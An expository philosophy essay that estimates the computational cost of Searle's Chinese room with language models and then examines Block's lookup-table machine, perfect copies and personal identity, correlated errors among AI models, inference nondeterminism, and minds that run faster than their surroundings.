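Searle first had small programs in mind. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written some that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. It is easy to picture someone working through such a program by hand. But Searle applied his conclusion to every program that simulates human thinking, including any that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which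 is which. Nobody in 1980 had a program that could pass, so nobody could say how much work the man in the room would have to do to run one.

### Six thousand years for each token

Language models now make it possible to estimate how much work the man in the room would have to do. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token using its parameters, which are numbers fixed during training. If it uses 100 billion parameters for every token, with about one multiplication and one addition for each, it performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A man who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. In a later version of the story, someone asks the room for its favourite colour, and it answers that it likes blue best but is also fond of green. An answer of a dozen tokens would take him about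 75,000 years.

Searle does not say how long the man takes. He stipulates only that nobody who looked at the answers could tell that their author knew no Chinese. However, he also says that he could pass the Turing test and fool native speakers, and no one would be fooled by a correspondent who spent 6,000 years on each token. This part of the story therefore needs a hidden stipulation that the man answers at conversational speed. With a program like this one, the following cannot all be true:

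- The room answers at conversational speed.
- One ordinary man does all the work by hand.
- The program needs hundreds of billions of operations for each token.

Even a program a hundred times smaller would keep him busy for 63 years per token. More people might help, as in the "Chinese gym" that Searle (1990) describes in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, a hall full of people who know no Chinese and together carry out the operations of a neural network. If each person worked at this pace, the gym would need 200 billion people, about 25 times the world's population, to produce one token a second, even if nobody ever had to wait for another's result.

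One could instead stipulate a man who works 200 billion times faster. But readers are confident that he would understand nothing because they know what ordinary people are like, and this man would not be ordinary. Memorising the rules raises the same difficulty, since even reading 100 billion parameters once, at one number a second, would take more than 3,000 years.

The remaining option is to let the room be slow. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) argues that a room that answered too slowly or too quickly would fool no one, which would make the argument pointless. This seems too strong, because the three-line argument requires only that the man could run the program, not that he could fool anyone by doing so. The 2021 paper also calls the scenario impossible because the man would have to search a table that grows exponentially with the length of the questions, but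 Searle allows the rules to be any program.

### Dennett on slow minds

Daniel Dennett thinks a slow room differs from a fast computer in a way that matters. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he argues that a creature, however complex, is not intelligent in practice if it cannot keep track of its surroundings quickly enough to look after itself. He imagines two machines running the same program, one of them built from beer cans and string and a million times slower. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world, so he says we may call the fast one a mind and not the slow one. If the fast machine produced a token every second, the slow one would take about twelve days per token, which is still 200,000 times faster than Searle's man.

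Dennett is concerned with a mind's speed relative to its environment, and does not claim that a mind appears at some critical speed. If all the events that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, it could think a hundred times more slowly without losing anything.

He also thought that only organic brains might be fast enough, and said he would bet a considerable sum that anything as clever in real time as the robot C-3PO in *Star Wars* had an organic brain controlling it. Language models on electronic chips now converse in real time, so he seems to have been wrong about conversation, but his objection to Searle does not depend on that bet.

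The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees with the objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Maudlin seems to be right about understanding. Dennett's argument works best for a creature that has to act before the situation changes, but the meaning of a question about hamburgers doesn't change while someone works out the answer.

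### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland use a parallel case to argue that Searle's story is misleading. In 1864, James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who tests this by having a man in a dark room pump a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet gives off electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. But it stays pitch-black, and the critic concludes that electromagnetic forces cannot be enough to produce light.

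The critic gets one quantity wrong, the rate at which the man moves the magnet, which is too low by a factor of about 10^15 to produce visible light. At one stroke a second, the waves are 300,000 kilometres long, while waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The room contains the waves that Maxwell's theory predicts, but they are much too long and weak for human eyes to detect, so we can't conclude anything about what light is from the darkness.

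Churchland and Churchland use the magnet case against a premise that Searle had by then made explicit, that manipulating symbols according to their shapes is never sufficient by itself for meaning. They agree with him that the room does not understand Chinese, and they doubt that conventional programs of rules and symbols will ever produce a thinking machine. But they argue that he cannot establish a general premise about symbols from how one very strange room appears. The psychologist Steven Pinker emphasizes speed more. He thinks Searle has slowed the computation until people no longer think of it as understanding, just as the man with the magnet slows the waves until nobody can see them.

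### Searle's answer

According to Churchland and Churchland, Searle insists that speed is strictly irrelevant, because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. His own account of programs supports him. He points out that a program consists of symbols and rules, which can be implemented in any physical medium, and that symbols, unlike electromagnetic radiation, have no physical powers of their own. A program is the same program at any speed, whereas a wave's frequency is part of what makes it visible light or a radio wave. Anyone who believes that running the right program is enough for understanding therefore has to accept that running it slowly is enough.

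That is a good answer to people who accept strong AI as Searle defines it. Dennett avoids this answer by holding that the right program is sufficient only on a suitably fast machine, which is a different claim from the one Searle set out to refute.

Searle still has to show that nothing in the slow room understands Chinese. The man's ignorance is good evidence about the man, but it is only an impression that nothing else there could understand. The luminous room shows how unreliable impressions can be when a quantity is far outside its familiar range, and the Chinese room is too slow by a factor of hundreds of billions. This does not show that the room understands anything. Maxwell's theory describes how the waves change with their frequency, so we can work out what would happen if the man moved the magnet faster, but nobody has a comparable theory of understanding.

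### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that needs almost no rules. He offers it as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. This definition is a form of *behaviourism*, the view that having a mind consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways.

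In Block's thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour where one side's contributions are all sensible. To keep that side's replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. Each time the judge replies, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. If the programmers have done their job, the machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only repeats what the programmers thought of. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a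 system produces its behaviour.

Even a much shorter conversation needs an enormous table. Suppose that the two sides together type 100 words from a vocabulary of 20,000. There are 20,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of possible exchanges is

20,000^100 = 2^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^430.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and a 19-word exchange already has more possibilities than that. Most of these strings are nonsense, and Block keeps only the sensible ones, but even ten sensible choices for each word of a 100-word conversation would leave 10^100. He also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 100 words, this machine would still need about 10^215 entries, since she can type whatever she likes. Block's own rough estimate for a full hour is 10^1500 conversations.

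### Why logical possibility is enough

Block accepts that these numbers may make his machine physically impossible, but argues that it only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, then nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe with different physical laws. A single coherent exception refutes this, much as Simmel's three wheels refuted the claim that everything must recur. The machine's description is coherent because the table is finite, however large. Block's argument is weakest in its judgement that such a machine would not be intelligent, since someone who accepts the definition could deny it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts the judgement but argues that it rests on the machine's linguistic behaviour,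 not on its internal processes.

Block also suggests, less convincingly, that some version of the machine might be physically possible. One of his proposals is to restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. That reduces the number of possible 100-word sequences from 10^430 to about 10^293. Block admits that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion. Larger reductions would have to come from regularities in conversation, such as grammar, facts about the world and what the speakers have already said. A program that used enough of these regularities would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

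### Computational cost and understanding

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses another reply to Searle, which is based on this possibility. Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist who works on *computational complexity*, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Researchers in this field usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the size n, such as n², and inefficient if they grow exponentially, like 2^n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

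In Block's table, each additional word multiplies the number of entries by the size of the vocabulary. A language model stores the same 10^11 or so parameters however long the conversation is, and each additional word adds to the computation instead of multiplying it. According to the reply that Aaronson describes, readers of Searle's story picture something as simple as a giant table, which could not exist, and rightly conclude that it understands nothing. A program small enough to exist could not store an answer to everything, so to explain how it converses, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons.

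Aaronson calls this reply "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to take a position on it. If it is correct, two systems could give exactly the same answers and only one be conscious, *because* only that one was efficient. He admits that this criterion for consciousness appeals to his pride as a complexity theorist.

Dennett had suggested a similar amendment to Block, defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the search for answers. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He also asks whether a system must avoid the explosion entirely or only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If a system must avoid it entirely, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also rely on methods that would become unmanageable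 for long enough tasks. He then imagines a computer that predicts a person's every reply by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. The computation need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, but he doubts that the computer would be thinking.

These replies make it hard to *define* understanding in terms of the resources a machine uses, but they are much weaker against the idea that using few resources is *evidence* of understanding. If a small machine can talk sensibly about almost anything, it cannot be relying on stored answers, and the alternatives mostly involve the sort of processing that Block's machine lacks. Searle would say that such processing is still only symbol manipulation, and no facts about efficiency can settle that disagreement.

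### Claims about concepts and claims about machines

Aaronson himself uses a lookup table too large to build to refute a claim about what computers could do in principle. The mathematician Roger Penrose had argued that no computer could match everything human mathematicians do. Aaronson supposes that 10^20 bits is a generous limit on what two people would exchange before one judged the other to be conscious. A table covering every conversation up to that length would be finite, so a computer could in principle look up its answers and be judged conscious too. Anyone who thinks computers cannot pass this test therefore has to argue that passing would take too many resources, and that argument depends on the size of the table.

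Block's machine has the same limits. It can be a counterexample to a definition of intelligence even though nobody could build it. But it gives no reason to suspect that a real computer that converses well is looking up whole conversations, because no computer could store even the complete table for 19 words. Sensible conversation can therefore be good evidence of intelligence in real machines, even if Block is right that it is not the same thing as intelligence.

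Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt draw a similar distinction for the Chinese room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that Searle refutes the claim that any program that passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands, but deny that he refutes the claim that people can build a computer that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding. Deciding the second claim requires examining actual programs, and they argue that some already meet the criteria.

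In 2001, Robert Damper dismissed Searle's story as useless because a program that could converse in Chinese was still science fiction. Programs now converse fluently in Chinese, and the unrealistic part of the story is the man who runs one by hand. The story can still test the claim that running a program is enough for understanding, since that claim is supposed to hold at any speed. But there is no reason to expect a machine that converses in real time to resemble a clerk with a rulebook, because no clerk could work that fast.

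## What a perfect copy is, and which assumptions it breaks

Many thought experiments stipulate a "perfect copy" of a person without saying in which respects the copy is perfect. If the programmers of Block's lookup-table machine filled its table with everything his Aunt Bertha might say, the machine would copy only her conversation. Readers also keep ordinary assumptions that hold partly because nobody has ever copied a person. They assume that at most one future person can be you, that someone else's choice stays the same while you think about your own, and that a second opinion adds evidence.

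### Grades of copy

A *physical copy* consists of the same kinds of matter as the original, in the same arrangement. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a scanner on Earth that records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. A machine on Mars then builds a new body from the recording, including the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Parfit specifies the copy down to its cells but does not say whether every electron matches too.

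A *functional copy* has parts that do the same work as the original's and are in the same states, so that each state and input lead to the same next state and output. It may be made of a different material. An *emulation*, a mind run on a computer by imitating the workings of a particular brain, would be a functional copy if it succeeded. A *behavioural copy* only has to respond as the original would. Block's machine would be a behavioural copy of Aunt Bertha, but only for an hour of typed conversation.

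A physical copy is normally a functional copy as well, and a functional copy is normally a behavioural one, but neither holds in reverse. The difference matters to people. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (Knight, 2020) imagines a travel agent who offers you a week in Tahiti for $10,000. For $6,000, the agent will send an exact physical copy of you while you lie under anaesthetic, and for $2,000, a copy that only looks, acts and talks like you. Someone tempted by the $6,000 offer could still find the $2,000 one worthless.

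A perfect copy and its original are still two things. Parfit distinguishes *qualitative* identity, or exact likeness, from *numerical* identity, or being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike without being the same ball. If you paint one red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball.

### Why copies diverge

Suppose that a mind's next state depends only on its present state s and its input x, according to a fixed rule F:

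next state = F(s, x)

Two copies that start in state s stay in identical states for as long as they receive the same inputs. Each copy receives only its own inputs, so when Parfit's traveller pinches himself, his replica feels nothing. Once one copy sees Mars and the other sees Earth, their states differ and they have different memories, so they may respond differently even to the same question.

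The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a duplicating machine that delays this divergence. You step into one box, and the machine assembles your duplicate in another box that looks the same. Both of you wake with the same apparent memories and see the same surroundings. Each thinks she is the original, for the same reasons, and neither can find out whether she is right.

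Physical copies in identical boxes might not stay alike for long, because chance events and tiny initial differences could still drive them apart. If a difference doubled every second, a mismatch of one part in 10^15 would grow to full size in about 50 seconds. So an author who stipulates a perfect copy at noon and assumes that the two still think alike at one o'clock is also assuming, without saying so, that nothing in between made their thinking diverge.

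### One person with two successors

Many people feel that a person goes wherever her memories and character go. Philosophers who develop this idea say that a later person continues your psychology if her mental states depend in the right way on yours, directly or through a chain of such dependencies.

Williams (1973), in *Problems of the Self*, reprints an argument he first published in the 1950s against the idea that having a past person's character and memories makes someone that person. He imagines a man called Charles who wakes up one morning with a changed character and a new set of apparent memories. They all fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, and some explain facts that had puzzled historians. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011), Williams points out that if this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his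 brother Robert at the same time. They cannot both be Fawkes, since Fawkes would then be in two places at once, yet any number of people could claim to remember doing what only he did. Williams concludes that nobody can be the same person as someone in the past without having the same body.

His *reduplication argument* applies directly to copying. Let A be the original, and let B and C be the people who exist afterwards:

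1. Anyone who continues A's psychology is A.
2. B and C both continue A's psychology.
3. B and C are two different people.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that B is A and that C is A. Identity is *transitive*, meaning that if B is A and A is C, then B is C. This contradicts premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the problem by counting people. The premises imply that the story contains exactly one person and also at least two.

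The thought experiment stipulates premise 2, and premise 3 is hard to deny when the two people can talk to each other by video. Premise 1 is the background assumption. It causes no trouble in ordinary life because nobody has more than one continuer.

The contradiction arises even without a copying machine, so premise 1 can't be saved by denying that a machine-made copy continues a psychology in the right way, a point on which philosophers disagree. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. If a surgeon could instead transplant the two hemispheres into two empty heads, both recipients would continue the patient's psychology, each through the patient's own brain tissue. Requiring the same brain instead of the same psychology doesn't help either, because a brain can be divided. When Parfit sets out the physical view of identity,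 he has to add that the continuity must not branch.

### The repairs and their costs

The usual repair extends this *no-branching clause* to psychology, so that a later person is you only if she continues your psychology and nobody else does. B and C both fail this test, so A has ceased to exist and two new people have replaced her.

Adding a non-branching clause makes the premises consistent, but whether you survive then depends on what happens to somebody else. The patient lives if the surgeon transplants one hemisphere and destroys the other, and dies if the surgeon saves both. If copying a brain state counts as continuing a psychology, someone could kill you by building your copy on another planet, without physically harming you. The clause is also hard to formulate. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, argues that earlier versions are inadequate and proposes a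 new one.

David Lewis denied that there was ever a single A. He thought of a person as a series of short-lived stages. On this view, B and C were two people all along who shared their early stages, like two roads that run together for a stretch and then fork. The transitivity of identity no longer leads to a contradiction, because B and C were never identical. But the view also makes the number of people in a room today depend on what someone does to them tomorrow.

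Parfit objected that Lewis had misdescribed the wish to survive. Suppose B dies soon after the division and C lives for many years. B wanted to survive but did not. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that before the division a single shared stage did the thinking for both, so it could not want one thing for B and another for C. Its wish had to be plural. Lewis thinks the wish was mainly "let at least one of us survive", which came true, rather than "let all of us survive". He compares this to insurance in a novel by Justin Leiber, under which a recording of your mind is played into a fresh body if you have a fatal accident. If you would be fairly content with that, you mainly want at least one of your continuers to survive.

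Someone who does not know that she is about to divide may simply wish "let me survive". That wish can't come true, because there is no single person for "me" to refer to. Lewis infers that she must also have the plural wish without knowing it, and that the rest of us must have it too, which many readers will not want to accept.

Parfit's answer is that identity is not what matters. Later in his story, an improved scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart. He will die within days, while his replica on Mars will live for another forty years, love his wife and finish his book. The traveller cannot believe that he is the replica, since they are talking to each other. Most people would conclude that his prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit holds that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, because what we have reason to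 want is that someone continues our psychology, whether or not that person is us.

This makes premise 1 much easier to give up, though one still has to give it up to remove the contradiction. If division preserves everything worth wanting, we lose little by saying that the divided person no longer exists. The drawback is that the traveller with the failing heart has to accept that his own death is much less bad than it seems to him. Parfit's approach seems the most useful of the three for thought experiments about copied minds, because an author can say how many minds there are, what each remembers and what each will do without first deciding which is the original.

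### Playing against your own copy

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, but it is easier to analyse with money. You and another player sit in separate rooms. Each of you can either *give*, which sends the other player $3,000, or *take*, which brings you $1,000. Your own payoffs are:

| Your choice | The other player gives | The other player takes |
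|---|---|---|
| Give | $3,000 | $0 |
| Take | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the other player does, you are $1,000 better off if you take. The same is true for her. So two players who reason this way both take and get $1,000 each, when they could have had $3,000 each.

Now suppose that the other player is your perfect copy, in an identical room, with identical instructions. It is easy to accept both of these premises:

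- *Matching*: whichever option I choose, my copy chooses it too.
- *Fixity*: my copy's choice stays the same, whichever option I choose.

If both options are really open to you, these premises contradict each other. Suppose your copy is going to give. By Fixity, she would still give if you took, but by Matching, she would take. The argument for taking compares payoffs within a column, so it relies on Fixity. Matching rules out one of the two payoffs in each column and leaves only the $3,000 you get if you both give and the $1,000 you get if you both take.

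One resolution is to keep Matching and give up Fixity. You then get $3,000 if you give and $1,000 if you take, so you should give. The argument for Matching is that you and your copy apply the same rule to the same input. To imagine that you take while your copy gives, you have to imagine some difference between the two rooms or minds, which the stipulation rules out.

The other resolution keeps Fixity and weakens Matching to the claim that you and your copy *will in fact* choose alike. The weaker claim is consistent with Fixity, because a fact about what will happen does not settle what would have happened if you had chosen differently. A causal decision theorist takes, because nothing she does can affect someone in a sealed room. She expects her copy to take too, and she leaves with $1,000, as she expects to in Newcomb's problem.

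So we can't work out what to do with a "perfect copy" until we know which kind of matching the phrase includes. The match also doesn't have to be perfect for giving to have the higher average payoff. Let q be the chance that the copy chooses as you do, and suppose it is the same for both of your options. Giving then yields 3,000q dollars on average and taking yields 4,000 − 3,000q, so giving has the higher average if q is more than two-thirds. If a copy has diverged from you but still matches your choice 70 per cent of the time, the averages are $2,100 for giving and $1,900 for taking. An evidential decision theorist would still give, while a causal one would take at any value of q.

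### A jury of copies

Suppose 101 judges vote on questions with two possible answers, and each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right on every question, independently of the others. On average about 61 judges are right, with a standard deviation of about five, so the number rarely falls below 51. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, which is an instance of a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the judges are instead 101 copies who always agree, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, because the copies are either all right or all wrong on each question.

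Most real panels fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures where with a formula from survey statistics. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of 101 judges is worth 101 independent votes if the correlation between their votes, φ, is 0, but only about nine if φ is 0.1 and one if φ is 1.

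Copies may regain some independence by using chance, as language models usually do when they choose their words. Whether this makes voting useful depends on how their accuracy varies between questions, which "right 60 per cent of the time" does not specify. Suppose that each copy has an 80 per cent chance of being right on half the questions and a 40 per cent chance on the other half, which averages 60 per cent. With 101 copies, the majority is nearly always right on the first half but right only about 2 per cent of the time on the second. Overall it is right about 51 per cent of the time, so voting makes the copies less accurate than any one of them alone.

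Something similar happens when people ask one language model the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which a model answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. Across all the models, agreement was still some evidence of correctness, though weak, but it was least informative for GPT-4.1, which repeated its answers most.

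### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies are not copies of each other, but they make the same errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was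 right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent.

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagree about such sentences, so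 some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But shared difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall.

Even the correlation between pairs of models does not show how often *all* of them fail. Suppose that each of three models is wrong half the time, and that no pair's errors are correlated. If either exactly one model or all three are wrong on every question, with the four possible patterns equally common, they all fail on a quarter of the questions. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong on every question, again with four equally common patterns, they never all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and tests it on 67 models. All 67 missed 5.2 per cent of the mathematics problems, while a model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests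 on only 17 problems. Whatever the exact rate, voting must fail on such problems, because no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong.

### Is an exact copy physically possible?

At the level of quantum mechanics, nobody could build a machine that copies everything. A particle can be in a combination of two states, such as "up" and "down", which we can write as a(up) + b(down). Suppose that a machine turns one "up" particle into two, and likewise one "down" particle into two. Quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine would turn our particle into the pair

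a(up, up) + b(down, down).

Two true copies of the particle would instead be

a²(up, up) + ab(up, down) + ab(down, up) + b²(down, down).

These are equal only if a or b is zero, which means the particle was not in a combination. No process can therefore copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, a result called the *no-cloning theorem*. Physicists can move such a state, but only by destroying the original. At this level, physics permits in principle something like Parfit's first trip, on which the traveller's body is gone by the time the new one exists. It does not permit the later trip, on which he walks out of the booth.

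Knight argues for the stronger conclusion that no physical process can copy a conscious state. He assumes that some physical state is enough to produce a particular conscious state of one person, Alice, and that if this physical state changes into another one that produces consciousness, the person is still Alice. If two copies of the state exist so far apart that no signal can pass between them, and they then diverge, Alice might experience what happens in both places, in only one, or in neither. Knight rejects "neither" because each copy would have been Alice if the other had not existed, and nothing at one place can affect the other in time. He rejects "both" because her experience in one place cannot depend on events in the other. He rejects "only one" because nothing could determine which one. A rule that the earlier copy is Alice would fail because, according to special relativity,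 there is no fact about which of two events came first if no signal can connect them.

This is the reduplication argument again, but relativity makes it harder to answer with a no-branching clause. Such a clause makes each copy's identity depend on whether the other exists, and here neither copy can affect the other. But the contradiction depends on assuming that the physical state determines *who* has the experience as well as what the experience is like. Without that assumption, we can say that two people had exactly similar experiences and then different ones. Knight expects this reply and answers that his conclusion would still hold, because nobody would have copied *Alice*. He may be right, but that conclusion is much weaker. The prisoner's dilemma and the jury require only a second mind in the same state as hers, and it leaves open whether there could be one.

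Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, had argued differently, claiming that a physical system carries traces of every quantum measurement in its past, so nobody could reproduce its state just by measuring its particles and arranging new ones to match. To extend this from matter to minds, Knight has to argue that each conscious state, too, could have arisen from only one history.

A mind may, however, depend only on the brain's functional level. Knight notes that if a conscious state depends only on how cells act as digital switches, one could specify it and reproduce it on a computer, but if it depends on quantum effects, the no-cloning theorem may prevent this. Memory and character cannot depend on keeping the brain's exact quantum state, because they last for years while that state constantly changes. Whether the same is true of consciousness is an open question. A thought experiment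 that needs only a copy with the same memories and habits can ignore the no-cloning theorem, as long as its author doesn't call the copy identical "down to the last particle".

### The same model, eighty different answers

For language models, the functional level is easy to copy. A model's parameters are numbers stored in a digital file, so anyone who has the file can duplicate it exactly and check every bit. The model uses its parameters to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, but at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. At that setting, the same parameters and the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

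Identical copies of a language model often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes a test in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

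The differences came from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large calculation, of the kind that models use, 1,000 times on the same chip, and every result was identical to the last bit. It found that the order did not vary for the reason many engineers had assumed, which was that the parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times.

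The number of other people using the server varied. To save time, a server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The probabilities therefore differ slightly between busy and quiet moments. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first. From then on the model is continuing a different text, and the answers diverge, as any copies do when their inputs differ. Giving copies the same input therefore takes more than giving them the same prompt, because other people's requests also affect the calculation.

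Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers then built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect the output, and that in models that reason at length before answering, a small early difference can change the chain of thought and affect accuracy.

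An author who wants two copies of a language model to always answer alike has to stipulate more than the same parameters and prompt, because rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. These differences do not make the copies independent, though, since both will still make any mistake the model is confident in.

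## A mind that runs much faster than its surroundings

Two copies of a mind stay alike only while they receive the same inputs, and running one faster is enough to make them diverge. If both watch the same clock but one thinks a thousand times as fast, it has a thousand times as many thoughts between ticks. Thought experiments about advanced AI often specify such a mind by its *speed-up factor*, the number of seconds of thinking it does per second of outside time. Authors less often say what else speeds up, although most of the consequences depend on it.

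### What else runs faster

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter separates an agent, which thinks and acts, from the environment it interacts with, and asks what happens when either or both run faster.

If the agent and its environment speed up by the same factor, the agent can't notice the change. Suppose each follows a fixed rule, as the copied minds did, and gets its inputs from the other. Shortening every step to a thousandth of its length leaves the same states in the same order, and none of those states contains a record of how long the step took. Hutter imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants run on the same computers as their surroundings. If the computers got faster, the inhabitants could tell only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to slow down.

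If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives fewer observations per hour of its own time. Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing the agent down, because more information arrives between decisions. Hutter compares this to having colleagues who respond very slowly. If they sped up, you would get more done, even though your own mind had not changed. He expects both gains to run out, because there is only so much to think about in a few observations and an agent can process only so much information.

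| What runs 1,000 times faster | Thinking time per observation | What the agent notices |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment | Unchanged | Nothing, unless it can see an outside clock |
| Agent only | 1,000 times as much | Its surroundings almost stand still |
| Environment only | A thousandth as much | Events rush past |

It is easy to stipulate that only the agent runs faster and then describe its working life as though its surroundings had kept up.

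### Did intelligence explode?

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Hutter asks who could observe one.

If a whole virtual society, including its laboratories, ran 1,000 times faster than ours, a problem that took its scientists 30 years would take 11 days by our calendar. We would count 1,000 times as many discoveries per year as before, but the scientists would count the same number as before. Both counts would be correct, because we would divide the discoveries by outside time while the scientists would divide them by subjective time, and the word "intelligence" does not specify which to use.

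Hutter doubts that outsiders would recognise an intelligence explosion either. They could record the fast society and replay it in slow motion, but replaying one day at human pace would take almost three years, so they would fall further behind. Eventually their instruments would be too slow to record it. The society would also have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if insiders notice nothing and outsiders see noise.

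It could have, since something can happen even if no one can recognise it. His slow-motion replay could serve as a test, at least in principle. If the society looks like an ordinary human one when replayed at human pace, only its speed has increased. If people still cannot follow how it solves its problems, however slow the replay, something besides speed has changed.

### One second lasts eleven days

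Now take a speed-up factor of one million, and suppose that only the mind runs faster.

| Event | Outside time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| A light signal travels 3,000 km | 0.01 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| A person says one word | 0.4 seconds | 4.6 days |
| A clock ticks once | 1 second | 11.6 days |
| A meeting takes place | 1 hour | 114 years |
| An experiment runs | 1 day | 2,700 years |

Ordinary conversation becomes impossible, because a person needs about four seconds to ask a ten-word question, which the fast mind experiences as 46 days. The mind could switch itself off between words, but then it would do very little thinking per outside second, which was the reason for making it fast.

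Talking to another fast mind works better, provided it is nearby. If the two are 3,000 kilometres apart, a question and its answer take at least 5.6 subjective hours to travel, and more than eight through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower. Colleagues that far apart would have to work together as people once did by letter.

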